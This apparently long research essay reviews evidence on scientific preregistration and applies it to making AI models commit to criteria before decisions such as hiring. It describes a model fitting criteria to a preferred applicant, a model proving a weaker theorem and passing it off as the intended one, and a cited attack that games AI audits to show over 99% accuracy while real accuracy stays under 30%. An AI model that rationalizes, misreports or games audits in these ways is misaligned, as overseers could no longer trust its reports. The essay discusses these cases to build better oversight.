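The largest drop in positive results after registration comes from medicine. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) covers 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for cardiovascular disease, all funded by the American National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI). Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on their primary outcome, the one measure meant to decide whether the treatment works. Of the 25 published from 2000 onward, only two (8%) did. The researchers had registered all of the later trials on ClinicalTrials.gov before publication, and none of the earlier ones.

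Kaplan and Irvin also found that in 12 of the 25 later trials, the treatment had a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than the primary outcome. If the researchers had been free to choose their outcome afterwards, they could have reported a success in nearly half of the trials, which is not far from the earlier 57%. This is better evidence than the drop itself because it does not depend on a comparison between decades. In the earlier period, 7 of the 30 papers had not identified a primary outcome.

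Still, much else changed around 2000. Kaplan and Irvin could rule out a few explanations. Trials used a placebo about as often before 2000 (60%) as after (64%), and companies helped pay for nearly all the later trials, which should have favored positive results. But ordinary heart care had improved, leaving new treatments less room to show a benefit. The institute was also directly involved in running nearly 80% of the later trials, whereas outside investigators had initiated most of the earlier ones.

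The paper's list of trials suggests that about half of the earlier trials measured an intermediate outcome, such as blood pressure, weight or the narrowing of an artery, compared with only four of the later ones. Intermediate outcomes are easier to change than the number of heart attacks or deaths. But among trials that measured deaths or clinical events, roughly 7 of 14 earlier trials found a benefit, compared with only 1 of 21 later ones, so the choice of measure does not explain the drop.

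Eighteen of the 25 later trials began in the 1990s, before ClinicalTrials.gov opened, so registration came too late to affect their original design. It could still have restricted how the researchers reported their results.

If registration caused the drop, it probably did so by stopping researchers from switching outcomes. *Will preregistration solve the replication crisis?* (Maziarz, 2026) instead takes the drop as evidence that registries reduced publication bias, the tendency for null results to stay unpublished. That seems wrong because there was little publication bias to remove. Kaplan and Irvin chose large trials because researchers publish nearly all of them whatever the result.

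*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) looked at the first hypothesis in each of 71 registered reports and 152 ordinary papers in psychology. The results supported the hypothesis in 44% of the registered reports and 96% of the ordinary papers. It is hard to believe that the 96% reflects everything psychologists tried, because nearly every hypothesis would have to be true and nearly every study large enough to detect the effect.

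But registered reports combine a fixed plan with outside review and a promise of publication, and the comparison cannot separate the effects of the three. Scheel and colleagues say only that less publication bias, fewer false positives or both are plausible reasons for the gap. An earlier version of the study, *Positive result rates in psychology*, adds that the gap may be somewhat smaller for original research than for replications, and that the researchers sampled the two groups of papers differently.

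### A test case from parapsychology

A low rate of positive results could mean fewer false positives, but it could also mean riskier hypotheses or studies too small to find real effects. Telling these apart requires knowing which hypotheses are true. Parapsychology, the study of alleged psychic abilities, comes closer to this than most fields, since most scientists would expect sound studies to produce positive results only as often as chance does.

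The Koestler Parapsychology Unit at the University of Edinburgh opened a registry in 2012. Its administrators review each plan for a confirmatory study and have asked for changes to almost every one. Researchers cannot alter or withdraw an accepted plan after testing begins. Wiseman and Watt (2026), in *Study preregistration*, compared the results of registered studies with those of unregistered studies in the same nine journals over the same period. The registered studies supported 16 of their 100 hypotheses, and the unregistered ones supported 95 of 204 (46.6%). Because one experiment can test several related hypotheses, they also calculated the share of experiments with at least one success, which was 33% for registered studies and 63% for unregistered ones.

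The registry held 53 confirmatory studies, but researchers had posted results for only 38. The missing studies are more likely to be failures than successes. Even if all 15 had succeeded, and had tested as many hypotheses per study as the others, the success rate would rise to about 40%, still below the rate for unregistered studies.

Other problems with the comparison are harder to dismiss. Studies were not randomly assigned to the registry, so the two groups may also differ in size, quality or opportunities for fraud. The unregistered studies all came from journals, whereas researchers could post registered results without publishing them, so publication bias may explain some of the gap. Watt helped found the registry, and the comparison was exploratory.

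Even the 16% is about three times the 5% that chance should produce if psychic abilities do not exist. Wiseman and Watt point out that registered experiments can still have design flaws, such as poor randomization or leaks that let participants learn the answer by ordinary means.

An older experiment in the same field gave a similar result. From 1976 to 1992, the *European Journal of Parapsychology* accepted some papers based on their study plans, long before mainstream journals tried this. Wiseman, Watt and Kornbrot (2019), in *Registered reports*, found significant results 8.4% of the time in these papers and 28.4% of the time in the journal's other papers.

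### A matched comparison that found no difference

The main evidence against preregistration comes from van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, in *Effectiveness of Preregistration in Psychology*. They matched 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 unregistered ones on related topics. They left out registered reports, so they tested the more common practice, in which researchers file a plan without a journal's approval.

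About 68% of the results were positive in both the preregistered and the non-preregistered studies. Effects were slightly smaller on average in the preregistered studies, but the difference was not statistically significant. The preregistered studies had larger samples, with an average of 960 participants against 537. A few huge studies inflated both averages, but the median was also higher for the preregistered studies (216 against 116). Researchers based the sample size on a calculation of how many participants they would need in 55% of the preregistered studies, against 23% of the others. Writing a plan may therefore have made researchers plan better, even if it did not make them more honest about their results.

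Larger samples detect more real effects, which could have hidden a fall in false positives. The researchers adjusted for sample size and still found no difference. But the estimate is imprecise, with a 99% confidence interval that includes a drop from 68% to about 55%, which would matter. The researchers also counted the result for each planned hypothesis in the preregistered studies, but nearly every test in the results sections of the others, which had no plan. Many of those tests may have been minor ones nobody had a reason to p-hack.

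The comparison therefore shows that a preregistration badge on a psychology paper is a poor guide to whether its authors went looking for significant results, though it does not show that preregistration is useless.

### Researchers often departed from their plans

One possible reason for the null result is that many researchers did not follow their registered plans. In *Comparing dream to reality*, Claesen, Gomes and colleagues (2021) checked all 23 papers that earned a preregistration badge from *Psychological Science* between February 2015 and November 2017. The papers had 38 plans, of which the team excluded 11. They could not clearly identify or access the final version of four plans, and the other seven lacked basic details such as a sample size or an analysis.

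Of the 27 remaining studies, two followed their plans completely and one disclosed every deviation. The other 24 (89%) did not fully disclose at least one deviation, and nine of them disclosed none. The table shows the parts of the plan where deviations were most common.

| Part of the plan | No clear deviation | All deviations disclosed | Some undisclosed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sample size | 16 | 6 | 5 |
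| Who or what to exclude | 10 | 5 | 12 |
| Statistical analysis | 9 | 5 | 13 |

Many of these deviations were trivial. In one study, the researchers planned to test 80 children, tested 81 by mistake, and disclosed the error. Other deviations bear directly on p-hacking. Fourteen studies reported analyses that were not in the plan, and only three of them disclosed all of these analyses. Five studies left out planned analyses, and two of those disclosed the omission.

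A deviation is not evidence of bad faith, and sometimes it improves a study. When Claesen and colleagues contacted the researchers, some said journal reviewers had asked for the change, and others said they had left out details such as the removal of duplicate internet addresses because everybody removes them. Undisclosed deviations are a problem because a reader who sees the badge and no mention of a change will assume the researchers followed the plan.

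Similar checks in other fields have mostly found the same thing. Claesen and colleagues cite a review of 20 gambling studies in which 65% had undisclosed deviations. According to The Transmitter's *Null and Noteworthy*, another analysis found that only 15 of 92 published studies fully followed their registration. *A systematic review of pre-registration in autism research journals* (2024) found that just four papers, 28% of its sample, followed the plan or disclosed every change. In clinical trials, where registration is much older, Wiseman and Watt report that the published primary outcome differs from the registered one about a third of the time.

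Sandoval-Lentisco, Tortajada and colleagues (2025), in *Preregistration of Psychology Meta-Analyses*, found the worst adherence to preregistered plans. A meta-analysis combines the results of earlier studies, so its authors must decide which studies to include and how to combine them. The researchers checked 23 such decisions in a random sample of 100 preregistered meta-analyses from 2021. All 100 deviated from their plans, and the typical one had nine deviations, eight of them undisclosed.

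That does not necessarily make meta-analysts less careful than the psychologists in Claesen's sample, because the two studies counted deviations differently. Sandoval-Lentisco and colleagues counted a deviation if the paper reported a decision that the plan had left out, and the typical plan covered only 13 of the 23 decisions. Claesen and colleagues gave vague plans the benefit of the doubt. A designer who wants to count a model's deviations must also decide whether to include decisions missing from the plan. If these never count, a model can improve its score by writing a vaguer plan.

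### Missing hypotheses and missing results

Sometimes the hypothesis itself changes. *The Uptake of Preregistration*, a 2026 study of sports science, examined 134 preregistered papers that stated a hypothesis. In 80 of them, the registration contained no hypothesis, and in another 13 it contained a different one. So in 69% of these papers, the registration could not show that the researchers had predicted what they said they had, and it would not have prevented HARKing (hypothesizing after the results are known).

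Papers also omit hypotheses that were preregistered. Maziarz cites a 2023 study by van den Akker and colleagues in which about half of the preregistered psychology studies left out at least one hypothesis in the plan. In the sports science study, 12 of 67 papers that reported no hypothesis had registered one. A missing hypothesis is harder to notice than an added one because readers can't find it without checking the registration.

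Some registered studies never report their results. *Update on the clinical trial landscape* found that between 8.7% and 24.5% of registered trials from the years before 2007 had posted results on ClinicalTrials.gov. For 2007, when the site added a database for results, the figure was 36%. These figures exclude results published only in journals, so they overstate how much is missing. But the gap is visible only because the trials were registered. Hilda Bastian argues in *Study Preregistration and Avoiding the Methods Fetish/Demonization Trap* (PLOS Blogs, 2024) that this visibility has been the great success of trial registries. Regulators and other researchers can count the trials that never reported and sometimes track down the data. This works because nearly everyone registers their trials; where registration is rare, researchers have no record from which to count the missing studies.

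Someone also has to check the registrations. *It's Ariely time* (2024), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, describes a paper on whether pledges of honesty make people more honest. All four of the paper's studies had preregistered plans on a public website. The blogger compared only the first study with its plan, which took some effort, and found that the plan did not include the published analysis. Bastian reports that only 12% of systematic reviews in anesthesiology included a search of trial registries, although such reviews are supposed to gather all the evidence on a question.

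### What may explain the conflict

The comparisons of positive results differ in how closely anyone examined the plan before the results came in.

| Comparison | Positive results, registered | Positive results, unregistered | Who examined the plan |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kaplan and Irvin, heart trials | 8% | 57% | The funder helped run most trials |
| Scheel and colleagues, psychology | 44% | 96% | Journal reviewers |
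| Wiseman and colleagues, early parapsychology | 8% | 28% | The journal |
| Wiseman and Watt, recent parapsychology | 16% | 47% | The registry's administrators |
| van den Akker and colleagues, psychology | About 68% | About 68% | Nobody, or someone checking that it was complete |

Wiseman and Watt conclude from this kind of pattern that registries reduce questionable practices only when they involve serious scrutiny and openness. Five comparisons in different fields can't support a claim that strong. Scrutiny also tends to come with other things that could explain the pattern, such as a guarantee of publication or a registry that doesn't let researchers hide a plan. But the claim is a reasonable guess, and there is separate evidence that the content of the plan matters.

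Brodeur, Cook and colleagues (2024) examined 15,992 test statistics from randomized experiments in economics for a typical sign of p-hacking, an excess of results that only just reach significance. Bastian, who heard Brodeur present the work, reports that preregistered experiments showed no less p-hacking than the others. Experiments with a full analysis plan did show less. A registration in economics may record little more than that an experiment will take place, whereas an analysis plan specifies which tests the researchers will run.

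Even a careful plan in ordinary language can leave room for p-hacking. Röseler (2025) argues in *Preregistrations without Code do not Prevent P-Hacking* that this is true even for a simple correlation, unless the plan includes the analysis code. Under a plan to "test whether income correlates with happiness," the researcher can still choose between two common kinds of correlation, decide what to do about people who skipped a question, and keep or remove a billionaire. Code settles most of these choices because it has to handle every row of the data somehow.

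Researchers may also fail to register a decision because they do not know they will have to make it. Maziarz cites a study by van Drimmelen and colleagues (2024), who observed medical researchers during a preregistered trial in the Netherlands. The registration left much unspecified, and the researchers made some decisions without noticing an alternative. Asking them for a more detailed registration would not have captured those decisions.

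*The potential of preregistration in psychology* (2024), which reports on 300 preregistered studies, supports the view that vague plans and undisclosed deviations keep preregistration from working. Van den Akker and colleagues found inconsistencies between plan and paper in how researchers defined their variables, collected data, chose a statistical model and decided what would count as support. The paper's comparison of plans written on two templates is less useful because, as the blog Data Colada objected, most of the plans on one template came from a contest that had screened them for completeness, while the plans on the other had not been screened.

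The remaining explanation is self-selection, which can bias the results in either direction. Careful researchers may be more likely to preregister, and they would probably produce fewer false positives even without a plan, which would make preregistration look better than it is. But if researchers preregister the hypotheses they are surest of, more of those hypotheses will be true, and the higher rate of positive results will hide any benefit.

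Bastian describes a trade-off that Scheel presented to a Royal Society workshop. With a registered report, a researcher who gets a dull result benefits because the journal has already agreed to publish it, but one who gets a spectacular result might have been able to publish it in a more famous journal. Researchers who expect a null result therefore have more reason to choose the format. That choice could explain part of the gap between 44% and 96%, though it is unlikely to explain all of it.

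Of the studies here, Kaplan and Irvin's is the least vulnerable to self-selection, because registration was compulsory for its trials, but the most vulnerable to confounding by other changes around 2000. No study randomly assigned researchers to preregister or not, so whether preregistration caused the observed differences remains an open question. Philosophers also disagree about why the timing of a prediction should matter at all.

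### What carries over to a protocol for models

For the employer with two applicants, the record of preregistration in human research suggests that a dated file does little by itself to prevent rationalization. A model could write "I will choose the better-qualified candidate" before it saw the applications, and then justify choosing either one. The commitment has to settle the choices that could otherwise change the outcome: how much each criterion counts, what happens if an application lacks some information, and how to break a tie. Where possible, it should be a scoring rule that a program can run. As in the Dutch trial, unforeseen decisions will come up, and the protocol needs a place for the model to record them as deviations.

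The employer can compare a model's two documents much more easily than a journal can compare a plan with a paper. Claesen and colleagues found that comparison difficult partly because researchers changed their terms, writing "racial prejudice" in one and "racial bias" in the other. An employer can require the model to use the same names for its criteria in both documents and have a program compare them every time. The program can also detect criteria that the model committed to and then never mentioned.

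The employer also needs a guarantee that every run is reported. Otherwise someone could run the model repeatedly, keep a run in which the commitment and the answer agree, and delete the rest. With a log that records each commitment when the model makes it, the employer could see which answers are missing, just as readers can use a trial registry to find unreported trials. The log would not show whether someone chose the criteria to favor a particular applicant, the equivalent of what Maziarz calls "pre-hacking."

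It is still uncertain how much preregistration would improve a model's answers, since people who register studies differ from people who don't. An employer using a model to assess job applications can avoid that problem by giving the same model the same applications with and without preregistering its reasoning.

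## What a commitment must hide, fix and expose

Suppose a model chooses applicant A and lists the criteria that A meets. Whether the model wrote the list before or after reading the applications, the list reads the same and A meets the criteria. It isn't obvious why the employer should care when the model wrote it.

Philosophers of science, who have argued about this since the nineteenth century, say that a hypothesis *accommodates* a result if someone designed it to fit that result, and *predicts* the result if it fits without having been designed to. A hypothesis can therefore predict a result that was already known. Astronomers knew about a quirk in Mercury's orbit long before Einstein developed general relativity, but Dellsén (2025), in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction*, notes that the theory is often said to have predicted the quirk, because Einstein apparently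 did not use it to build the theory.

William Whewell thought successful predictions carried special weight. John Stuart Mill replied that they were suited to "impress the ignorant vulgar," and John Maynard Keynes later called their special virtue "altogether imaginary." The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) reports Keynes's explanation that predictions seem better because people who propose a hypothesis before they have the data usually have some other reason to believe it. That reason strengthens the hypothesis, so a lucky guess made without one gets no extra support from coming before the data.

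### What the order can reveal

Most philosophers who defend prediction today accept much of this. They hold that the order doesn't matter in itself but can be evidence of something that does. In Patrick Maher's thought experiment, one man watches 99 coin flips, recites the results, and predicts that the 100th flip will be heads. Another man writes down the same list before the first flip, and his first 99 entries prove correct. Almost anyone would rather bet on the second man's last entry, although the two lists are identical.

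The chance of guessing 99 flips correctly is (1/2)⁹⁹, or about 1 in 6 × 10²⁹. Even if we had given the second man only a one-in-a-billion chance of having a reliable method, his success makes luck by far the less likely explanation. The first man has shown only that he can repeat what he saw. But in Marc Lange's version of the example, the flips strictly alternate between tails and heads, and the second man's advantage nearly disappears. Anyone can see the pattern in the list, so it matters much less how each man came by the list.

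Hitchcock and Sober (2004) argue in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting* that accommodation is a problem when it leads to overfitting. Measurements contain errors, so a curve that passes through every point fits the errors as well as the pattern and will predict new points badly. In their example, Penny builds a theory on part of a data set and then accurately predicts the rest, while Annie builds hers on the whole set. Annie may have overfitted, whereas Penny's success with data she had not used is evidence that she did not.

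If we can inspect both theories, we may not need that evidence. Statisticians can estimate how well a family of curves will predict new data with a score based on the Akaike information criterion:

score = log P(data | best-fitting curve) − *k*

Here *k* is the number of adjustable parameters, so an extra parameter has to raise the first term by more than one to be worth including. If we can calculate this score for both theories, Hitchcock and Sober see no further reason to care who predicted what.

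Nobody can calculate such a score for a paragraph that recommends a job applicant, but the paragraph can still have adjustable parameters. Suppose applicant A scores 8 out of 10 for experience and 4 for education, while B scores 5 and 9. A wins if experience counts for more than 62.5% of the total, and B wins if it counts for less. Many employers would accept either 55% or 70% as the weight for experience. A model that sets the weight after reading the applications can therefore pick either applicant and present the choice as the result of a scoring rule. If A scored higher on both criteria, A would win under any weight, so it would not matter when the model set it.

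John Worrall makes a similar point about physics. Researchers who assume that light is a wave can calculate the wavelength of sodium light from the light and dark bands in an experiment. They cannot then count the good fit between those bands and that wavelength as evidence that light is a wave.

### How easily a false claim could have passed

The philosopher Deborah Mayo explains the value of prediction through *severity*. A test is severe if a false hypothesis would very probably fail it. If 90% of wrong answers come with convincing rationales, asking for a convincing rationale is not a severe test, because a wrong answer has only a 10% chance of failing it.

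P-hacking makes a test less severe. Rubin (2025), in *Preregistration does not improve the transparent evaluation of severity in Popper’s philosophy*, gives the example of a researcher who plans three tests at the 5% threshold and reports only the one that gives a significant result. If no effect exists, the chance of at least one significant result is

1 − (1 − 0.05)³ = 0.14

A reader who sees one test will think it had a 95% chance of rejecting a false hypothesis, when the procedure of three tests had only an 86% chance. A plan that lists all three lets the reader correct this. Andrew Gelman makes the related point in *preregistration like random sampling controlled experimentation* (2017) that a p-value depends on how the researcher would have analyzed other data, which the results in a paper cannot show.

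The psychologist Daniël Lakens bases his case for preregistration on Mayo's account. In *The value of preregistration for psychological science*, Lakens (2019) says the goal of preregistration is to let others judge how capable a test was of proving a prediction wrong. In a blog post, Lakens (2024) concedes that we could trust scientists who do not mention flexible analysis, but people who think science should not depend on trust need something they can check. In another post from that year, he says he does not expect researchers with a different philosophy of science to preregister, and that open lab notebooks may suit exploratory work better.

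This argument applies well to models, since an overseer has even less reason to accept a model's claims without checking them than a scientist has to accept a colleague's.

### Judging the argument instead

Szollosi, Kellen and colleagues (2020), in *Is Preregistration Worthwhile?*, reject two common arguments for preregistration: that it solves statistical problems such as multiple testing, and that it makes researchers think harder. They argue that a statistical test is informative about a theory only to the extent that the statistical model matches the theory, and that a dated plan does not improve the match. An earlier draft gives the example of a random prediction that happens to come true, and argues that nobody would trust the "theory" behind it more because someone had registered it.

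The psychologist Eric-Jan Wagenmakers went through that draft sentence by sentence in *A Breakdown of “Preregistration is Redundant, at Best”*. He agreed that preregistration can't make up for a weak theory, but he defended it as "a crutch for a crutch" because statistics helps science, and preregistration helps keep human bias out of the statistics. Fields with strong theories need this protection too. Astrophysicists, whose theories are far stronger than psychologists', still commonly hide the data from the people who analyze it.

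Donkin and Szollosi replied in *Unpacking the Disagreement* that researchers can rigorously test a post hoc explanation on existing observations if it has implications beyond what they introduced it to explain. If such tests were impossible, they argued, there would be endless good explanations for everything, yet many advanced fields have no theory that explains all their observations.

An employer can test a stated reason without a commitment by removing evidence, as described earlier. If a model's stated reason for choosing candidate A is her management experience, removing that experience from the evidence should make the model less likely to choose her.

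The advice to judge an argument and ignore its timing only helps readers who can judge the argument. *Even those with strong theories should preregister their studies* (2025), a talk at the SIPS conference in Budapest, makes this objection about psychology. A strong theory may gain nothing in principle from registration, but few readers have the skill and time to tell whether a theory is strong. A model's overseer has the same problem, and the model can also argue for either side. A commitment is most useful when the overseer cannot evaluate the argument unaided.

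### Rubin's two objections

Rubin argues that preregistration does not help anyone judge severity as Karl Popper understood it. For Popper, the severity of a test depends on how much more probable a hypothesis makes the evidence:

severity = P(*e* | *h* and *b*) / P(*e* | *b*)

Here *e* is the evidence, *h* is the hypothesis and *b* is background knowledge. If a result has a 90% probability under the hypothesis and a 10% probability on background knowledge alone, the severity is 9. The formula does not account for when the researcher thought of the hypothesis or how many others they tried first. Popper expected scientists to be biased toward their own theories and relied on colleagues with different biases to criticize them.

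Rubin is right about Popper's formula, but it measures how well the evidence supports a claim. The employer also wants to know whether the model's stated reasons produced its choice, which the formula doesn't measure. The employer may also have nobody to do the criticizing. A second model could do it, but one from the same developer may have the same biases.

His other objection accepts Mayo's definition. Suppose a researcher registers a standard test that assumes two groups vary equally, but the data show that they don't, so the researcher sensibly switches to a test that allows for unequal variation. An error rate describes what a procedure would do over many samples, and other samples would have prompted other sensible changes. Nobody knows how many, so nobody can calculate the error rate. Rubin concludes that a plan open to such changes, as most seem to be in practice, makes severity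 no easier to judge than having no plan. Forbidding changes does not help, because the researcher would then have to use the wrong test on some samples.

Rubin discusses and rejects Lakens's answer that peers can check whether the other defensible analyses give the same result. He is right that such a check does not yield an exact error rate, but his conclusion seems too strong. A reader who sees the original plan, the change and the results of both tests knows much more than one who sees only the final test.

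The objection is also less serious for models. Scientists can rarely repeat an experiment thousands of times, so their long run is hypothetical. An employer can run a model on thousands of pairs of applications and count how often it departs from its commitment and how often a bad choice still passes the comparison. Rubin thinks fixed plans suit quality control in factories, where people know the process well, and screening many applications for the same job may be more like that than like research. Rubin also warns that registering a plan may make researchers cling to it and overlook better tests. A model might likewise stick to poor criteria.

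### What the model can already see

Psychologists typically register a study before the data exist. *Improving statistical reporting in psychology* notes that preregistration can also be useful when the data already exist, though readers then need some assurance that the researcher had not looked at the relevant results.

A model that has to state its criteria before it answers usually has both applications in its prompt already, and it may encode its answer before it writes anything. It can then write criteria that favor the applicant it is going to choose. Those criteria would still be an accommodation, even though they come before the answer in the text.

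So a commitment constrains only what depends on information the model does not yet have. The table gives some examples.

| What the model sees before it commits | What it sees later | What the commitment can prevent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The job description | Both applications | Fitting the criteria to an applicant |
| Applications without names or universities | The names and universities | Changing a provisional choice unnoticed because of them |
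| The job description and full applications | Nothing new | Only a later change of criteria |
| A multiple-choice question without its options | The options | Working backward from an option |
| Today's news | Tomorrow's events | Fitting a forecast to the outcome |

Removing names and universities from applications is weaker protection than it looks. The model can still choose criteria that favor a particular application, and a hometown or a student society may reveal what the employer removed. The hidden information must also be absent from the model's training data. If a model "forecasts" an election that took place before its training ended, it may just repeat a result from that data.

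Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) show in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* what can go wrong when a commitment comes too late. They studied audits in which a company proves that its AI model is accurate or fair without revealing the model. The company commits to one model so that it can't switch to another after the audit, but in many of these schemes it can see the auditor's test data before it commits. The researchers exploited this by constructing training data that produced a model with over 99% accuracy in the audit and less than 30% on fresh data of the same kind. Six of the nine published schemes they examined were at least partially vulnerable. The attack works without breaking the commitment because the company chooses its model after seeing the test. The remedy is to use test data that are independent of the model and its training data.

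### Four conditions for a useful commitment

A commitment helps an overseer only if bad answers are less likely than good ones to pass the comparison with the record. A protocol has to meet four conditions for this to be true.

1. The model has not yet seen something that could bias its answer. Otherwise it can settle on an answer and write a commitment to match.
2. Nobody can change the record afterwards. Otherwise the model or its operator can rewrite the commitment to fit the answer.
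3. The record is specific enough for an answer to contradict it. Otherwise every answer passes.
4. Someone compares the answer with the record. Otherwise nobody discovers a contradiction.

A protocol that fails one condition gains little from meeting the others. For example, if a promise is vague, the employer can't make it more specific by storing it securely. A protocol that meets all four conditions can still produce a bad answer, because a model can commit to bad criteria and then follow them exactly.

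### Making the record specific

Wicherts, Veldkamp and colleagues (2016) say in *Degrees of Freedom in Planning, Running, Analyzing, and Reporting Psychological Studies* that a preregistration should be specific, precise and exhaustive. In their usage, a *specific* plan describes every step from the hypothesis to the final report, a *precise* plan allows only one interpretation of each step, and an *exhaustive* plan rules out any other steps.

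A plan can look detailed and still leave many choices open. Wicherts and colleagues list 34 kinds of choice that psychologists can exploit. If an experiment has three conditions, for example, a researcher can compare all three, compare any two, or merge two and compare them with the third, which makes seven possible analyses. Naming a questionnaire as the main outcome does not settle how to score it, and predicting that one thing "affects" another lets the researcher claim success whichever way the effect goes.

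The employer's scoring rule can fall short in the same ways. "Relevant experience counts for 60%" is imprecise because the model can decide later whether an internship is relevant. "One point for each full year of paid work in payroll, up to ten" leaves much less to decide later. Wicherts and colleagues would make the commitment exhaustive by adding the word "only." Without it, a commitment to consider experience and education would still let the model bring in "cultural fit" after reading the applications.

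Having tried preregistration themselves, they admit that this standard is hard to meet. When the rules do not cover an application, the commitment can at least require the model to stop and refer it to a person.

### Fixing the record

Many employers can meet the second condition by saving the record where the model cannot edit it. But that may not satisfy a rejected applicant or a regulator, who has to trust that the employer did not edit it either. The worry is reasonable, since *Big little lies*, a compendium of p-hacking strategies, notes that researchers sometimes write their preregistrations after the fact.

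A *cryptographic commitment* lets outsiders check. One common kind uses a hash, the short fingerprint of a text described earlier.

1. The employer's software takes the model's commitment, *m*, and generates a long random value, *r*.
2. It computes a hash of the two together, *c* = H(*m*, *r*), and sends *c* to an outsider before the model sees the applications.
3. After the model has answered, the employer reveals *m* and *r*. The outsider computes the hash again and checks that it equals *c*.

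Luck and colleagues describe the two properties that any such scheme needs. *Hiding* means that *c* reveals nothing about *m*. *Binding* means that nobody can feasibly produce a different message that matches the same *c*. Hiding requires the random value *r*. Without it, if *m* could only be "applicant A" or "applicant B," an outsider could hash both phrases and see which one matched *c*. Hiding matters when others could exploit an early look at *m*. Applicants who knew the exact scoring rule could tailor their applications to it, and a second model that saw the first one's answer might copy it.

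The hash does not contain a reliable date, so the outsider has to receive it before the model gets the applications. Binding also does not stop an employer from preparing two commitments, one favoring each applicant, and later revealing the convenient one, so the outsider should accept only one commitment for each decision.

Even a perfect scheme of this kind fixes only the text, not the computation behind the answer. The model can commit to sensible criteria, choose an applicant because of their university, and explain the choice using those criteria. More advanced cryptography helps a little. In the systems that Luck and colleagues discuss, a company can prove that an answer came from the model it committed to, running on the customer's own input. That would show the employer which model made the choice, but not whether the model based it on experience or the university.

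### Comparing the answer with the record

With only two applicants, the employer learns little when a choice agrees with the commitment. Suppose the model ignores its scoring rule and picks the applicant from the more famous university. If fame has no connection with the rule, the choice will still agree with the rule half the time. One match therefore multiplies the odds that the model followed its rule by at most two.

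Ten matches in ten pairs would multiply those odds by up to 1,024, because matching all ten by chance is as unlikely as correctly predicting ten coin flips. But if the rule also favors the applicant from the famous university in 80% of pairs, ten matches multiply the odds by only about nine. The employer will learn more from pairs where the rule favors one applicant and the suspected bias favors the other.

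The comparison also has to cover the evidence. Dellsén points out that a scientist who fits a hypothesis to existing data has no need to fake the data, while one who has made a prediction may be tempted to. A model that has already fixed the weights of its criteria is in a similar situation. If it leans toward candidate B, it can no longer change how much experience counts, but it can give B a generous score for experience. Someone should therefore check the scores against the applications, because a program that checks only the arithmetic would miss an inflated score.

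### Answers that need no commitment

Some answers can pass a severe test no matter when the model thought of them. Mayo's example is the average score of a class on the SAT, an American college admission test. Someone adds up the scores, divides by the number of students, and proposes the result as the class average. They built this hypothesis entirely from the data, yet it would almost certainly not fit the data if it were false.

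The same is true of a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a mathematical argument. A proof that Lean accepts is valid whether the model planned it from the start or found it after 500 failed attempts. Repeated attempts are a problem in statistics because each test has some chance, α, of passing a false claim. If α is zero, 1 − (1 − α)*ᵏ* is zero for any number of attempts, *k*.

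Timing can still matter for the statement to be proved. Lean checks that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement means what the user intended. A model that fails to prove the intended theorem might prove a weaker one and present it as the original. The user can prevent this by fixing the formal statement before the model starts, then letting it search for a proof by any method.

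Other cases are less clear. In 1919, astronomers photographed stars near the sun during an eclipse to test Einstein's prediction of how much the sun would bend their light. Two sets of results supported him and a third appeared to refute him. The astronomers rejected the third because they concluded that the sun's heat had damaged a mirror. This explanation looks like a convenient excuse, and they used the same blurred images to form and test it. Mayo argues in *Preregistration has a socio-epistemological and a logical rationale* (2026) that a hypothesis tested this way can still pass a severe test, although the philosopher Robert Hudson has questioned whether the astronomers had good enough grounds to discard the result.

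A model that ignores a reference letter after reading it raises the same question. If the stated reason is that the letter describes a different person, the employer can easily check, and it hardly matters that the model had no rule for this beforehand. If the stated reason is that the letter lacks enthusiasm, the employer can't easily tell whether the model would have given that reason for ignoring a letter for the other applicant. A rule for scoring letters, written before the model read any, would help the employer judge this.

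## Committing to criteria and evidence before a verdict

An employer can judge every applicant's qualifications accurately and still discriminate by changing how much each qualification counts. In *Constructed Criteria*, Uhlmann and Cohen (2005) had people consider applicants for the job of police chief. Each applicant was a man or a woman, and was either streetwise with little formal education or well educated with little street experience. People saw the same strengths and weaknesses in men and women. But they decided that the job required the qualifications the man had, so they gave education more weight when the man was educated.

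A second experiment used a job that people associate with women, professor of women's studies, and the criteria shifted in the woman's favor. In the third, some people had to commit to their hiring criteria before learning the applicant's gender, and among them the discrimination disappeared. Because the researchers controlled who committed in advance, this is evidence that the shifting criteria helped cause the discrimination and didn't just excuse it.

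The experiments were small and used invented applicants, and the same preferences might not appear today. Still, they test the idea behind committing to criteria in advance more directly than the studies of preregistration do.

### Do language models shift their criteria?

Many developers use an *LLM judge*, a language model that scores or compares texts, to evaluate other models. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, looked for shifting criteria in such judges. They collected 650 questions with six answers each and had judges compare every pair of answers twice, swapping the order the second time. If the verdict did not reverse with the order, they counted the pair as inconsistent. When one model had written all six answers, so that the answers were similar in quality, the best judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was inconsistent on 25% of pairs.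 (People did no better. When two different graduate students judged the two orders, 33% of pairs were inconsistent.)

The researchers then had a judge write one rubric for each question and use it for every pair of answers to that question. Inconsistency fell by 16.1%, and the number of verdicts that would have to change to produce a coherent ranking fell by 11.0%. These are relative reductions, so a judge that was inconsistent on 40% of pairs would still be inconsistent on about 34%.

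Feng and colleagues conclude that judges apply different criteria to different pairs, and that a fixed rubric partly prevents this. That is probably right, but they compared a reused rubric with no rubric, so some of the gain may come from having any written criteria, even if the judge wrote new ones for each pair. A judge can also be perfectly consistent and still biased, as with reversed questions.

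### Turning a rubric into a fixed checklist

Even a rubric fixed in advance can leave a judge a lot to interpret. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes rubrics that score several qualities separately from those that break each quality into yes-or-no questions. The second kind leaves less to interpret, because the judge only has to decide whether something is present.

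Hong, Yao and colleagues (2026) take a similar approach in *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores*. Their procedure, RULERS, grades a text in five steps.

1. A language model converts a human rubric into a set of traits, a checklist, descriptions of the score levels and rules for citing evidence. For student essays, it produced four traits and 20 checklist items.
2. Software stores the result, computes its hash and reuses it unchanged for every text.
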